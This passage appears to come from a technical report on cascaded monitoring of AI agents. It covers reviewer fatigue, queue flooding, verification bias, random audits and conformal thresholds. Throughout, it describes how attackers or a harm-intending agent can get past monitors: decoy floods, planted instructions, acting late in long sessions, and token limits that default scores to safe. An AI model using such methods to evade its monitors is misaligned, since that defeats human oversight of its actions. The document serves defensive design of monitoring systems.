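If 50 routine actions precede the harmful one and the first stage escalates 88% of them, the reviewer has read 44 when the harmful action arrives. That is 19 over the limit of 25, so the harmful action gets through about 40% of the time. If the first stage escalates only 26% of routine actions, the reviewer has read 13 and is still fully reliable. The attacker then needs about 100 routine actions for the attack to start working, and about 250 to reach the maximum success rate of 80%.

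Turan assumed this fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people. The success rates count only harmful actions that the reviewer lets through. A first stage that escalates fewer routine actions usually has a higher threshold, so it also clears more harmful actions. An operator can lower the threshold to make the first stage harder to fool, but this makes flooding easier. Only a first stage that separates harmful from harmless outputs more accurately helps with both problems.

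Too many false alarms can lead people to dismiss real ones. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) describes the theft of 40 million payment card records from the retailer Target. Monitoring software correctly flagged the intrusion, but the security team dismissed the warnings, possibly because it was overwhelmed by false alarms, and the thieves had three weeks to copy the data. Nobody seems to have caused the false alarms on purpose.

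Some operators avoid an overfull queue by fixing its size. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) explains that review capacity usually determines how much a monitor may flag. Suppose reviewers can read 1,000 outputs a day, and the system sends them the 1,000 highest-scoring ones. An attacker who submits 1,000 decoys that score 0.95 can fill the queue and raise the effective threshold above 0.8. A harmful output that scores 0.8 then goes unreviewed, although reviewers would have seen it without the decoys.

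An attacker might also be able to cause false alarms on other users' work. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested language models that check whether an AI agent should make a payment. Instructions planted in the material the models read made small models from every family tested reject correct payments. Three leading commercial models ignored such instructions in all but one case. A cheap first stage is more likely to be a small model, so an outsider might be able to make it escalate the work of many innocent users.

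### When the queue is full

Once the review queue is full, the operator has to either hold escalated outputs or let them through unreviewed. If the operator lets them through, an attacker can get harmful outputs cleared by flooding the queue. If the operator holds them, the attacker can only cause delay, though delay may be the attacker's goal.

Suppose the queue contains 1,000 outputs from honest users, one of them harmful, and holding each output costs its user $1. Holding them all is worthwhile if the harmful one would do more than $1,000 of damage. If an attacker then adds 9,000 harmless decoys, holding everything still costs about $1,000, because delaying a decoy harms nobody. But the share of harmful outputs falls from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, and an operator who looks only at that share might wrongly decide that the queue is no longer worth reading. If the decoys make honest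 users wait longer, the cost will rise, which is a reason to deal with the decoys rather than release the whole queue.

The operator can give each account its own place in the queue and a limited share of the reviewer's time, so that a flood mostly delays the person who sent it. This works poorly if the attacker has many accounts or has caused false alarms in other people's work. The operator can also decide which outputs must wait based on how much harm they could do. For example, a coding agent's request to read a public web page might go ahead during a flood, while a request to delete a database waits.

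The fail-safe rule for broken monitors has to hold in the surrounding software too. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) describes a filter for an agent's outgoing messages. The filter runs inside a program that ignores crashed add-ons, so it turns any crash into an explicit order to cancel the message. During Anthropic's red-teaming, bugs in the surrounding infrastructure sometimes created effective jailbreaks, so an attacker may not have to fool any classifier.

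### Which defences help

Random review of cleared outputs addresses the weakest-stage problem because an attacker who fools the first stage may still face review. It works best against someone who uses the same method many times. A 1% sample would miss a single harmful output 99 times in 100, and a review that comes after the output has taken effect can only limit further harm.

A second cheap check on all traffic can find misuse that a small sample would miss. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic asks Claude to assess each conversation right after it responds. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Since June 2026, the method has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.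 The percentages exclude any harm that the stronger classifier missed, and an attack that misleads the model during the conversation might also mislead its assessment.

Monitors that see different evidence help most inside the first stage, provided that stage clears an output only when all of them rate it safe. An attacker then has to fool every monitor at once.

Zanolini's results support this. Attacks that reliably got a monitor to approve a fraudulent payment worked through one source of evidence and affected only the monitors that read it. A rule requiring approval from readers of at least two sources was as safe as the best rule that simply counted votes, and it blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4%. But one attack caused so many wrongful rejections that only readers of a single source still approved, which did not satisfy the rule. Adding a fixed program that compares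 the payment details and isn't affected by persuasive text solved the problem for the attacks tested. In a clear-only cascade, those wrongful rejections would have gone to a reviewer instead of blocking payments.

Limits on retries slow the search for a weakness. Anthropic counted queries only from participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, over 100 times the 0.05% refusal rate on ordinary traffic. An operator who tracked refusals by account could notice that kind of search long before it reached the 198,000 queries that led to the one weakness found in the final system. But an attacker can spread attempts over many accounts, or practise on a copy of the monitor if one is public. A limit on refusals also won't stop an attacker who has found a method that works, because cleared outputs don't count towards it.

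Passing the first-stage score to the reviewer protects against attacks on the reviewer. With Anthropic's weights and a cut-off at zero, the text classifier would have to score an exchange below about −7.3 to outweigh a first-stage probe score of 6, so lowering the classifier's score slightly is not enough. This does not protect against an attacker who has already fooled the probe. Sharing the score also lets first-stage errors affect the final decision, so an attacker who can raise the scores of innocent outputs could cause wrongful refusals as well as unnecessary reviews.

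## How reliable is the reviewer that gets the rest?

A clear-only cascade leaves the final decision on every suspicious output to the reviewer. This makes sense only if the reviewer judges those outputs better than the first stage would. A large test by Anthropic found the opposite for people clicking through a coding agent's requests, and independent research on screening and alarms helps explain why.

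### One dangerous command per session

For a study published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published five of the counts below, including the total of 1,053, and the rest are calculated from those.

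| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Suppose auto mode had sent all 937 commands it flagged to the testers for a final decision, and they had behaved exactly as before. The cascade would have stopped 137 of the 1,053 commands, a recall of 13%. If the testers could have added blocks but not lifted any, the combination would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The testers would therefore have caught only six commands that auto mode missed, and letting them overrule it would have lost most of its recall.

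The testers would probably have taken more care, though, if a monitor had flagged the dangerous command. In the study, it looked like any other prompt. The testers were also busy with a coding task, while an operator can employ people whose only job is to judge escalated actions. People do read some requests closely. In Anthropic's usage data, they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of permission prompts. A user may reject a plan because it is poor engineering rather than because it is dangerous, but the user has evidently read it.

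Anthropic, which sells auto mode, commissioned the comparison. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not in their own codebases, so they had little to lose if a folder was deleted. Anthropic does not report how many harmless prompts the testers rejected. A monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100% on this test, though auto mode's 0.4% false-positive rate in earlier tests suggests that it did not succeed by blocking indiscriminately.

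The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Turan's simulated reviewer, described earlier, starts at 100% and never falls below 20%, so even the testers' early rate was lower than the simulation's lowest.

Anthropic found a smaller gap in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker evidence because users choose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the percentages depend on what the safety systems flag in each mode.

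### What approval rates can show

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August post. An earlier post put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if 99% were harmless. Users' settings are more telling, since 62% have switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

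People who review an agent's code carefully may still be careless about approving its commands. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often, so awareness of the danger does not seem to be enough to make people review closely. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and they may understate how often they approve actions without reading them.

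*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80, users had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command without showing its effect on files, so careful reading would not always have helped. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

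Past approvals are a poor guide to what a user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust. An agent that learned its permissions from such approvals could treat an action as permanently allowed because a tired user had approved it.

Users can approve fewer prompts by hand without being less attentive. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. They may be watching the work as a whole instead of each command. This could catch an agent going wrong over several steps but might be too slow to stop a single deletion.

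### People judging what a model escalates

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the closest direct test of a clear-only cascade with human reviewers. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other 7 were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested.

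One group of people decided on every action. Another group decided only on those a language model escalated. The model could allow an action or escalate it, but not refuse it. It allowed 8 required actions and escalated the other 3 along with all 7 cases of overreach, which raised the share of overreach among the actions people saw from 39% to 70%.

People still approved 46.1% of the overreach, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw everything. Yan did not test this difference directly, and it is small enough to be due to chance. But the model's filtering brought no visible improvement, and the cascade stopped only 54% of the overreach even though its first stage had perfect recall.

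The group with the filter spent longer on each decision, about 12 seconds instead of 8, but perhaps only because the model had removed the easy cases. The prompts described each action in neutral words, so it is unclear whether people would do better if the model explained why it had not cleared an action. Some approvals may also have been deliberate. For example, 84% of this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which went beyond the task but which many travellers would welcome. People may also have been more permissive than usual because no real money or messages were at stake.

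A third group of participants wrote their own rules for each kind of action. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so an operator can't rely on reviewers to notice that their oversight is failing.

### Why people miss rare things

A similar problem occurs in visual search, where people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, or low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

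Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Even with the added cases, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers.

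All six radiologists found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, and at least one found each of the other eight, so all 15 were visible. The laboratory and the clinic differed in more than prevalence, but it would be odd if radiologists tried harder in an experiment than with apparently real patients. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory. The difference could be chance, but it fits the usual explanation that people who expect more targets are more willing to report one.

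Removing harmless outputs should help the reviewer catch harmful ones, but an ordinary first stage may leave too many harmless outputs in the queue. Take the earlier example of a million outputs, 100 of them harmful, where the first stage escalates 98 of the harmful ones. If it also escalates 1% of the harmless outputs, the reviewer still reads about 100 harmless outputs for each harmful one. About 1% of the queue is then harmful, and the radiologists missed 30% at that level, though nobody has shown that the same percentages apply to people reading commands. To make the queue half harmful, the first stage could escalate only 98 of the 999,900 harmless outputs, a false-positive rate of about 0.01%.

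Telling people to look harder is unlikely to solve the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed, including forcing a delay before answering and showing searchers which areas they had not yet looked at. But in an experiment where 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, planting test targets and giving immediate feedback on them improved detection of the real ones.

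Planting targets seems to help by making targets feel more common, and it helped more with targets that resembled the planted ones. Planted deletion commands might therefore help a reviewer notice real deletions without helping much with data leaks. Airports project images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags, mainly to train and assess screeners. But in the breast-screening comparison, planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

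### Repeated alarms and suggested answers

Alarm fatigue is a decline in people's response to warnings after they receive too many. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined 1.27 million care reminders and 326,000 drug alerts sent to 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit. Acceptance fell by another 10% for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient.

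Seeing more patients made no difference. Acceptance of new reminders also did not fall steadily over the months after their introduction, which suggests that clinicians were not simply getting used to them. The decline among Anthropic's testers happened within a single session, so both findings can be true. Ancker and colleagues observed clinicians without assigning them different numbers of reminders, so other differences between clinics may explain part of the pattern. If the pattern applies to agents, an operator should combine ten retries of the same command into one case instead of sending a reviewer ten prompts.

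An attentive reviewer can still defer to the machine, a tendency called automation bias. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested for it in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Real products may be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, so these figures don't predict how many mistakes a hospital would make.

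In a clear-only cascade, the reviewer sees only outputs that the first stage did not clear, so any bias from the first stage's flags mainly pushes the reviewer towards condemning them. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* measured this kind of bias in nine readers of brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the scans in the false-alarm test as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% with false AI flags. Very experienced readers did not change their ratings.

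If reviewers behave like the inexperienced readers, the first stage regains much of the power to condemn outputs that the design took away. An operator could show reviewers the suspicious command and the relevant instructions, and reveal the first stage's opinion only after they record their own. Their initial judgment would lack some useful information, but a person can't discount a suggested verdict as precisely as a formula can discount a score.

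A human reviewer can again become biased towards clearing a case when an automated investigator summarises it for them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports another mammography study, in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. The readers also looked less at the cancers. A summary that describes a harmful action as routine could have the same effect on a reviewer who would otherwise have read the log.

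### Model reviewers have lapses too

Auto mode's block rate stayed flat as the testers' sessions grew longer, but a model can miss more dangerous actions in much longer sessions. *Classifier context rot* tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 on records of coding agents. When 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came first, the models missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often than in the original records. They did worst when the action was in the middle of the record. One model that did not reason before answering caught only 5% of dangerous actions when 500,000 tokens came before them and 100,000 after.

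Letting the models reason usually helped. Regular reminders to look for malicious actions helped with obvious attacks, but not with subtler ones that had long stretches of harmless work before and after them. Checking more often also helped, because the monitor had more chances to see an attack soon after it happened. Newer models may do better, but a reviewer that passes a test on short records should still be tested on records as long as those it will receive. Otherwise, an agent that intends harm could wait until late in a session to act.

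Averages can hide which models have the problem. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two that were almost perfect on short sessions were barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted the drop. In a separate condition, the transcript contained no evidence to distinguish a violation from proper behaviour, and the monitors scored about 50% at every length. Using a stronger reviewer doesn't help when the transcript lacks the necessary evidence.

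Model reviewers can also be too lenient, as auto mode's slower stage sometimes is. But an operator can rerun a model on the same thousand cases after each change to its instructions, which is much harder to do with a team of people.

### Hours, deadlines and automated investigators

Suppose an operator monitors one million actions a day and escalates 1% of them to people. At two minutes each, the 10,000 reviews take about 333 hours. If each person reviews for six hours a day, the operator needs 56 reviewers on duty. Each would judge about 180 actions a day. If 98 of the escalated actions were harmful, each reviewer would see fewer than two of them on average. At the 8.5% escalation rate of auto mode's fast filter, the reviews would take over 2,800 hours a day.

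A deadline further raises the number of reviewers needed, because cases don't arrive evenly. Fourteen people reviewing nonstop could just keep up with the average flow of 10,000 cases, but they would fall behind after any busy hour and have no spare time to catch up. Twenty people on duty could absorb ordinary variation, but a deliberate flood that doubled the queue would still overwhelm them.

OpenAI expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. An overloaded or undecided reviewer therefore causes an unnecessary pause rather than a missed incident. But the alert itself may take up to 30 minutes, so an agent could keep working for an hour after the system first detects a problem.

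Such a rule is practical only if few alerts reach people. According to *How we monitor internal coding agents*, in March 2026 OpenAI was checking 99.9% of its internal coding traffic with GPT-5.4 Thinking, a strong model that saw each full conversation. IT Brief UK reports that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts over five months, out of tens of millions of trajectories. At about seven alerts a day, spending an hour on each would take roughly one person's working day. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI's own tests. The monitor also flagged everything that employees had separately reported, but those reports would not include harm that nobody noticed.

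Automated investigators can reduce a larger queue to a similar size. Suppose one checks the 10,000 escalated actions in the example, sends 95% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones to human reviewers, and clears the rest. The reviewers then receive about 93 harmful actions and 198 harmless ones. They could spend ten minutes on each instead of two and finish in under 50 hours.

The investigator clears five harmful actions that people would otherwise have seen, but it raises the share of harmful actions in their queue from 1% to 32%. If people missed 30% of the harmful actions in the original queue, as the radiologists did in the clinic, they would catch about 69. If they missed only 12% in the shorter queue, as the radiologists did in the laboratory, they would catch about 82. Adding a stage that can clear outputs lowers recall if the reviewer's accuracy stays the same, but can raise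 recall if the shorter queue makes the reviewer more attentive.

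## How can wrongly cleared outputs be found?

An operator's records show verdicts only for outputs that reached the reviewer, so they leave out every harmful output that the first stage wrongly cleared.

Suppose a service produces a million outputs, of which 160 are harmful. The first stage escalates 100,000 outputs, including 100 of the harmful ones. The reviewer identifies 95 of those 100 as harmful, and a second reading of the escalated outputs finds the other 5.

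| What happened to the harmful output | Number | In the records as harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer condemned it | 95 | Yes |
| Reviewer cleared it, second reading found it | 5 | Yes |
| First stage cleared it | 60 | No |

If the first stage clears 60 of 160 harmful outputs and the later stages catch 95 of the other 100, the records show only 100 harmful outputs and an apparent recall of 95%. The true recall is 95 out of 160, or 59%. The records would look the same if the first stage had cleared 6,000 harmful outputs instead of 60.

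Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients whose first test was positive. Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983, and Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer:

- The scan is abnormal for 100 patients. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50.
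- The scan is normal for 400 patients. Of these, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5.

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. The correction applies the cancer rate among the biopsied patients in each group to the whole group. Two-thirds of the 100 patients with abnormal scans is about 67 cancers, and an eighth of the 400 with normal scans is 50, so the scan's recall was about 57%. The correction assumes that only the scan result affected who had a biopsy. If doctors biopsied the 40 patients with normal scans because they had symptoms, an eighth is probably too high for the whole group.

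According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 found that 26% had this bias without their authors recognising it. A cascade without audits is worse off than the scan study because it has no equivalent of the 40 biopsies to correct the bias with.

### Random audits and the rule of three

Operators can find wrongly cleared outputs by sending a random sample of cleared outputs to a reviewer. If harmful outputs are rare, most samples will contain none, so operators need to know how much they can conclude from a clean sample.

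*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a rule that also applies to random audits of cleared outputs. If a complication has not occurred in *n* operations, and *n* is above 30, its true rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For audits, if a share *p* of cleared outputs is harmful, the probability that *n* random audits find no harmful output is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*). This probability falls to 5% when *np* is about 3.

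The table applies the rule to the example, in which the first stage cleared 900,000 outputs.

| Audits, all clean | Upper limit on wrong clearances | Harmful outputs that could be among the 900,000 | Lowest recall still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 50% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 87% |

A cascade that misses nine harmful outputs in ten can still go through 3,000 audits without one finding a harmful output. In the example, where 1 in 15,000 cleared outputs is harmful, this would happen 82% of the time. Bounding the rate at 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 audits, which would cost $6,000 with a model at 2 cents each, or take people 5,000 hours at a minute each. An operator can spread the audits over several months, but only if the monitor, the agent and the traffic stay much the same.

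Finding one harmful output also leaves the total very uncertain. One in a sample of 3,000 gives an estimate of 300 among the 900,000, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 1,700. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in medicine. In a published study of a test for cervical cancer, the corrected recall was 100% because no patient with a negative test was found to have the disease. One patient with the disease and a negative test would have lowered it to 70%.

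Estimating the rate of wrong clearances to within 20% of its true value requires finding about 100 harmful outputs, which is practical only when wrong clearances are common. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) built a simple keyword filter for 1.7 million news comments. It classified nearly 95% of all comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. About 4.1% of the comments it let through were toxic, so a few thousand labels would be enough to estimate that rate. At a rate of 1 in 15,000, an equally close estimate would take 1.5 million audits, more than the number of cleared outputs in the example.

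### Auditing more where mistakes are likelier

An operator can find more wrongly cleared outputs with the same number of audits by sampling more heavily near the threshold. Suppose 50,000 of the 900,000 cleared outputs scored just below the threshold and contain 50 of the 60 harmful ones. The other 850,000 scored much lower and contain 10. The operator audits one in 10 of the first group and one in 200 of the second, which makes 9,250 audits. On average, the operator would find about 5 harmful outputs this way, compared with 0.6 if the same number of audits were spread evenly.

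The raw count now exaggerates the problem, so the operator weights each harmful output found by the inverse of its chance of selection. One from the group near the threshold counts as 10, and one from the other group counts as 200. If the operator finds five near the threshold and none elsewhere, the estimate is 50 harmful outputs. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* uses the same weighting when it adjusts its thresholds from random checks.

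The heavy weights also make the estimate imprecise. One harmful output found in the low-scoring group would add 200 to the estimate, and even if all 4,250 audits there are clean, the 95% upper bound from the rule of three is still 600 harmful outputs. An attacker who has learned to fool the first stage will often produce very low scores, so sampling near the threshold is likely to miss successful attacks, though it works well for finding ordinary mistakes.

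*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses weighted sampling every day to estimate the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts. A post's chance of selection rises with its views and with a risk score from Pinterest's safety models, and a small constant gives even the lowest-scoring post some chance. The weighted samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone.

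In a simulation, using the risk score to choose audits narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power, which concentrates the sample much more on high scores, made that interval almost three times as wide. A less accurate score also widened the interval but didn't bias the estimate. An operator can therefore use the first stage's score to choose audits even if it is unreliable, as long as every cleared output keeps a reasonable chance of selection.

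### What the auditor can't recognise

The rule of three assumes that the auditor recognises every harmful output in the sample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from zero events. If an auditor recognises 70% of harmful outputs, 300,000 audits that find no harm put the upper bound on the rate at about 1 in 70,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. More audits won't reveal a kind of harm that the auditor can't recognise at all.

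Audits should use better evidence than the live check had. A reviewer with five seconds may see only a command, while an auditor can run it in an isolated environment, see which files it changes and read what the agent did next. Human auditors also face an extreme form of the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare, because they might read 15,000 outputs for each harmful one.

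False alarms by the auditor make the estimate too high. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the measured violations are false. In the cascade example, an auditor with that false-positive rate would flag about 9 harmless outputs in 9,000 evenly spread audits, compared with an average of 0.6 harmful ones. A second person therefore has to read every flagged output before anyone counts it.

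### Planted tests, later outcomes and old logs

Audits require a lot of review mainly because nearly everything in the sample is harmless. An operator can avoid this by planting known harmful outputs in the traffic and counting how many the first stage escalates. If it escalates all of 300 planted cases, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on its miss rate for similar cases. The surrounding program has to stop a planted command from running if the first stage clears it.

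Planted tests are fast enough to repeat every day, but they cover only the harm their designers thought of. For example, a high score on planted deletions does not show whether the cascade would catch an unfamiliar kind of data leak. Planted cases may also be easier to recognise than real ones, especially if they come from a few templates.

Outcomes such as Meta's reverts and incidents, or user complaints, can reveal kinds of harm that nobody planned for, but they arrive late and leave out harm that nobody notices or reports. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports and the measured share of rule-breaking views. They point out that some users don't report harmful content because they went looking for it.

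An operator who stores outputs can also run them through a newer monitor, which covers every cleared output instead of a sample. If the new monitor flags 0.1% of the 900,000, people read about 900 outputs, a tenth of the work of the weighted audits. If they find 40 harmful ones, the first stage wrongly cleared at least 40, but the total remains unknown because the new monitor may miss some of the same harmful outputs as the old one.

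Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, measured how often a second classifier catches attacks that the first one misses. The attacks added computer-optimised text to a harmful prompt. The second classifier flagged 37 of the 49 attacks that the first scored as safe, and missed the other 12, but the attacker had targeted only the first. When an attacker knew about and targeted both classifiers in a related pair, 11 of 20 attacks ended with low scores on both.

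### Setting the threshold from labelled data

Audits measure the errors of a threshold already in use, and statistical methods can also help choose one. The usual approach is to adjust the threshold until the monitor misses, say, 2% of harmful cases in a test set. This gives a single estimate with no guarantee, and the miss rate in live use may be quite different, as *ConformalGuard* (2026) explains for false positives.

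Conformal risk control adds a margin for the limited amount of data. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use it to limit either false alarms or misses. For a first stage that clears outputs with low suspicion scores, limiting misses to 2% works as follows:

1. Collect harmful outputs that resemble those in live traffic and that nobody used to train the monitor. Suppose there are 499.
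2. Score each one with the first stage. For a trajectory that the monitor scores repeatedly, use the highest score.
3. Find the largest number of misses *k* for which (*k* + 1) / (499 + 1) is at most 2%. Here *k* is 9.
4. Sort the scores and set the threshold at the tenth lowest, so that nine of the harmful outputs fall below it.

The 1 is added because the next harmful output is equally likely to take any of the 500 places in the ranking. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the lowest 10, which has a 10 in 500, or 2%, chance of happening.

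This limits the average miss rate over the sets of 499 outputs the operator might have collected. The set the operator actually collects will give a true miss rate above 2% almost half the time. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that holds with a chosen confidence. For 95% confidence, the operator could let only about 4 of the 499 outputs fall below the threshold, so the monitor would escalate more outputs.

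The lowest limit the method can guarantee depends on the number of labelled harmful outputs, *n*. Even with no misses, the formula gives 1 / (*n* + 1), so a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 harmful outputs. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) notes that with too few labelled violations, the method blocks everything. In a clear-only cascade, it would instead escalate every output.

A poor monitor can also meet the guarantee, but only by escalating many outputs. When Schirmer and colleagues monitored mathematical reasoning, a separate checking model caught over 90% of wrong solutions at a false alarm rate near 30%. The original model's confidence in each token, which is available without running a second model, caught about half.

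Verification bias can also enter through step 1. The easiest harmful outputs to collect are those that reviewers have already confirmed as harmful, all of which scored above the old threshold. Calibrating on them would always suggest that the threshold could safely be raised. The next collection would then contain only outputs that scored above the new threshold, and the threshold would rise again. The operator also needs harmful outputs found by auditing cleared traffic, weighted to account for how they were chosen.

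A guarantee's usefulness depends on what it limits as well as how low the limit is. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to an agent that operates a phone. A fast model either lets a tap or swipe go ahead or sends it to a slower model, which can stop the action, ask the user or tell the agent to think again. The guarantee limits harmful actions that go ahead as a share of all proposed actions. Like the accuracy guarantee described earlier, it offers little protection against rare harms, because a first stage could meet a 1% limit in the example by clearing everything.

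### When the guarantee stops holding

All of these guarantees assume that live outputs come from the same mixture as the labelled ones. *Conf-Guard* (2026), a method for detecting jailbreaks spread over several turns, sometimes failed to meet its guarantee when its thresholds came from 10 attack strategies and the test used 3 others, though it often still performed well.

Ordinary changes in traffic can have the same effect. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) tested fixed thresholds for agents' tool calls as the mix of calls changed. Violations exceeded their 2% limit when the change reached about 0.41 on a scale from 0 (an identical mix) to 1 (a completely different one).

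Reweighting the labelled cases can help if the operator knows what has changed. Suppose messaging apps make up 20% of the labelled cases but 40% of live traffic. Feng and colleagues would count each messaging case twice. This corrects for messaging's larger share of traffic, but not for a new kind of fraud within messaging. Automatic estimates of the weights can also fail. In Leong's tests, they collapsed without warning for three of four classifiers, and the reweighting then had no effect.

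An adversary deliberately breaks the assumption by searching for harmful outputs that score low. The input itself may not have to change. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) studied language models that see other agents' answers. A method designed to include the right answer 90% of the time did so only 74% of the time when all the other agents gave the same wrong answer. The operator could recalibrate on known attacks, but the attacker can then search again.

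### A falling escalation rate

If the escalation rate drops from 10% to 5% over a few months, the agent may have become safer, users may be asking for more routine work, or the first stage may have stopped detecting harm. Wei and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in counts of removed posts, which can rise because there is more hate speech, more moderation or a new policy.

A steady escalation rate also doesn't show that the first stage is still catching harmful outputs, because nearly all escalations are false alarms. If the first stage in the example started missing every harmful output but flagged the same harmless ones, its escalation rate would fall only from 10% to 9.99%.

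Leong found that a tight token limit could lead a monitoring system to clear harmful outputs. Monitors that reason before answering can run out of tokens before they give a score, and the program may then fill in a default. At a limit of 16 tokens, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no valid scores in 100 attempts. At 46 tokens, half of o3's scores on simple harmless prompts were valid, but it needed 117 tokens to reach that rate on harmful prompts with attack text. With a limit between the two, o3 would score most of the harmless prompts but fail to score most of the attacks. If the default means "safe", the attacks go through and the logs look normal.

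Automatic alarms can detect a change in the scores without labels. Leong compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with an earlier reference set and detected 86.8% of artificial shifts. Most of the shifted prompts were harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, so real drift would often be harder to detect. On mixed traffic, false alarms rose more than fivefold until Leong recalibrated the alarm. These alarms also can't show whether the monitor's accuracy has changed, since a safer agent would shift the scores too.

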